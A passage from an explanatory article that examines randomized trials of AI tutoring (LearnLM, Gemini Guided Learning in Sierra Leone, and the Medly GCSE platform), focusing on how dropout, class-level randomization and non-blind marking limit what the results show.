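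The trial also can't show what LearnLM would have done by itself. Tutors most often changed its messages to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience. Without tutors, more students might have become annoyed and given up.

Switching students between LearnLM and human tutors made the comparison more precise, because the same students experienced both. But it also blurred the difference, since a student could carry something learned from LearnLM into a later session with a human, and some tutors said that supervising LearnLM had taught them new ways to ask questions. The switching also means the trial can't measure what months of AI tutoring would do.

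According to Contractor and Reyes, the LearnLM team ran a later, longer trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned 48 whole math classes either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test.

Randomizing whole classes prevents students with AI from sharing it with classmates in the control group. But 1,423 students in 48 classes provide less evidence than 1,423 students assigned individually, because one excellent teacher can raise a whole class's results. The study's margin of error accounts for this. However, the analysis is missing about a fifth of the 1,763 students who enrolled.

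### When students drop out

Missing students were a bigger problem in a trial of Medly, an AI platform for practicing for GCSEs, the exams students in England take at about age 16. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned science students either to use Medly for about half an hour a week or to revise the same topic for the same time in any other way. The comparison was demanding because some students in the control group used other educational websites.

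After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 and the control group 11.39, adjusted for scores on the first test. The difference of 2.56 marks is 0.33 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.48). The two tests used different questions, none of which appeared on Medly during the trial.

Of the 929 students who took the first test, only 644 took the second. The dropout rate was 33.2 percent in the control group and 27.7 percent in the Medly group. Random assignment can't keep the groups similar if different kinds of students leave each one.

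Suppose a control group and an AI group each have 100 students, all with the same score on the first test. In each group, 50 students are motivated and will score 20 on the second test, while the other 50 will score 10. Suppose also that the AI has no effect, and that 33 students leave the control group and 28 leave the AI group.

| Who leaves | Average of remaining control students | Average of remaining AI students | Apparent effect of the AI |
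|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Only unmotivated students | 17.5 | 16.9 | −0.5 |
| Only motivated students | 12.5 | 13.1 | 0.5 |
| Motivated students from the control group, unmotivated ones from the AI group | 12.5 | 16.9 | 4.4 |

The difference between the dropout rates of 33 and 28 percent matters fairly little. The large error arises when different kinds of students leave the two groups, which could happen even if the rates were identical. For example, keen students might leave because they didn't get the new platform, while less keen students might leave because they got it and found it tedious. Adjusting for the first test doesn't help here, because all of these students had the same score on it.

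Dropout could explain the whole Medly result if the missing Medly users would have scored about 4.2 marks below those who stayed, and the missing control students about 4.2 marks above those who stayed. Each gap is roughly half a standard deviation, after allowing for first scores. This is possible, but it would take a fairly strong and lopsided pattern of dropout.

In physics, 38 percent of students dropped out, compared with 21 percent in chemistry, yet the effects were almost identical (0.31 and 0.32 standard deviations). If dropout had produced the result, one might expect a larger effect in physics. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because both estimates are imprecise.

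Another weakness is that the marking wasn't independent or blind. An AI marked the written answers, and each student's own teacher then checked the marks and could change them, so a teacher who liked Medly could have been slightly more generous to its users. Medly also paid for the evaluation, although a separate organization, WhatWorked Education, carried it out.

Medly users scored about 0.18 marks higher on the second test for each additional practice question they answered. Companies often advertise figures like this, but Harrison and colleagues point out that motivated students both practice more and score higher. They call their overall result preliminary and recommend repeating such short trials as the software changes, with fewer dropouts and independent marking.
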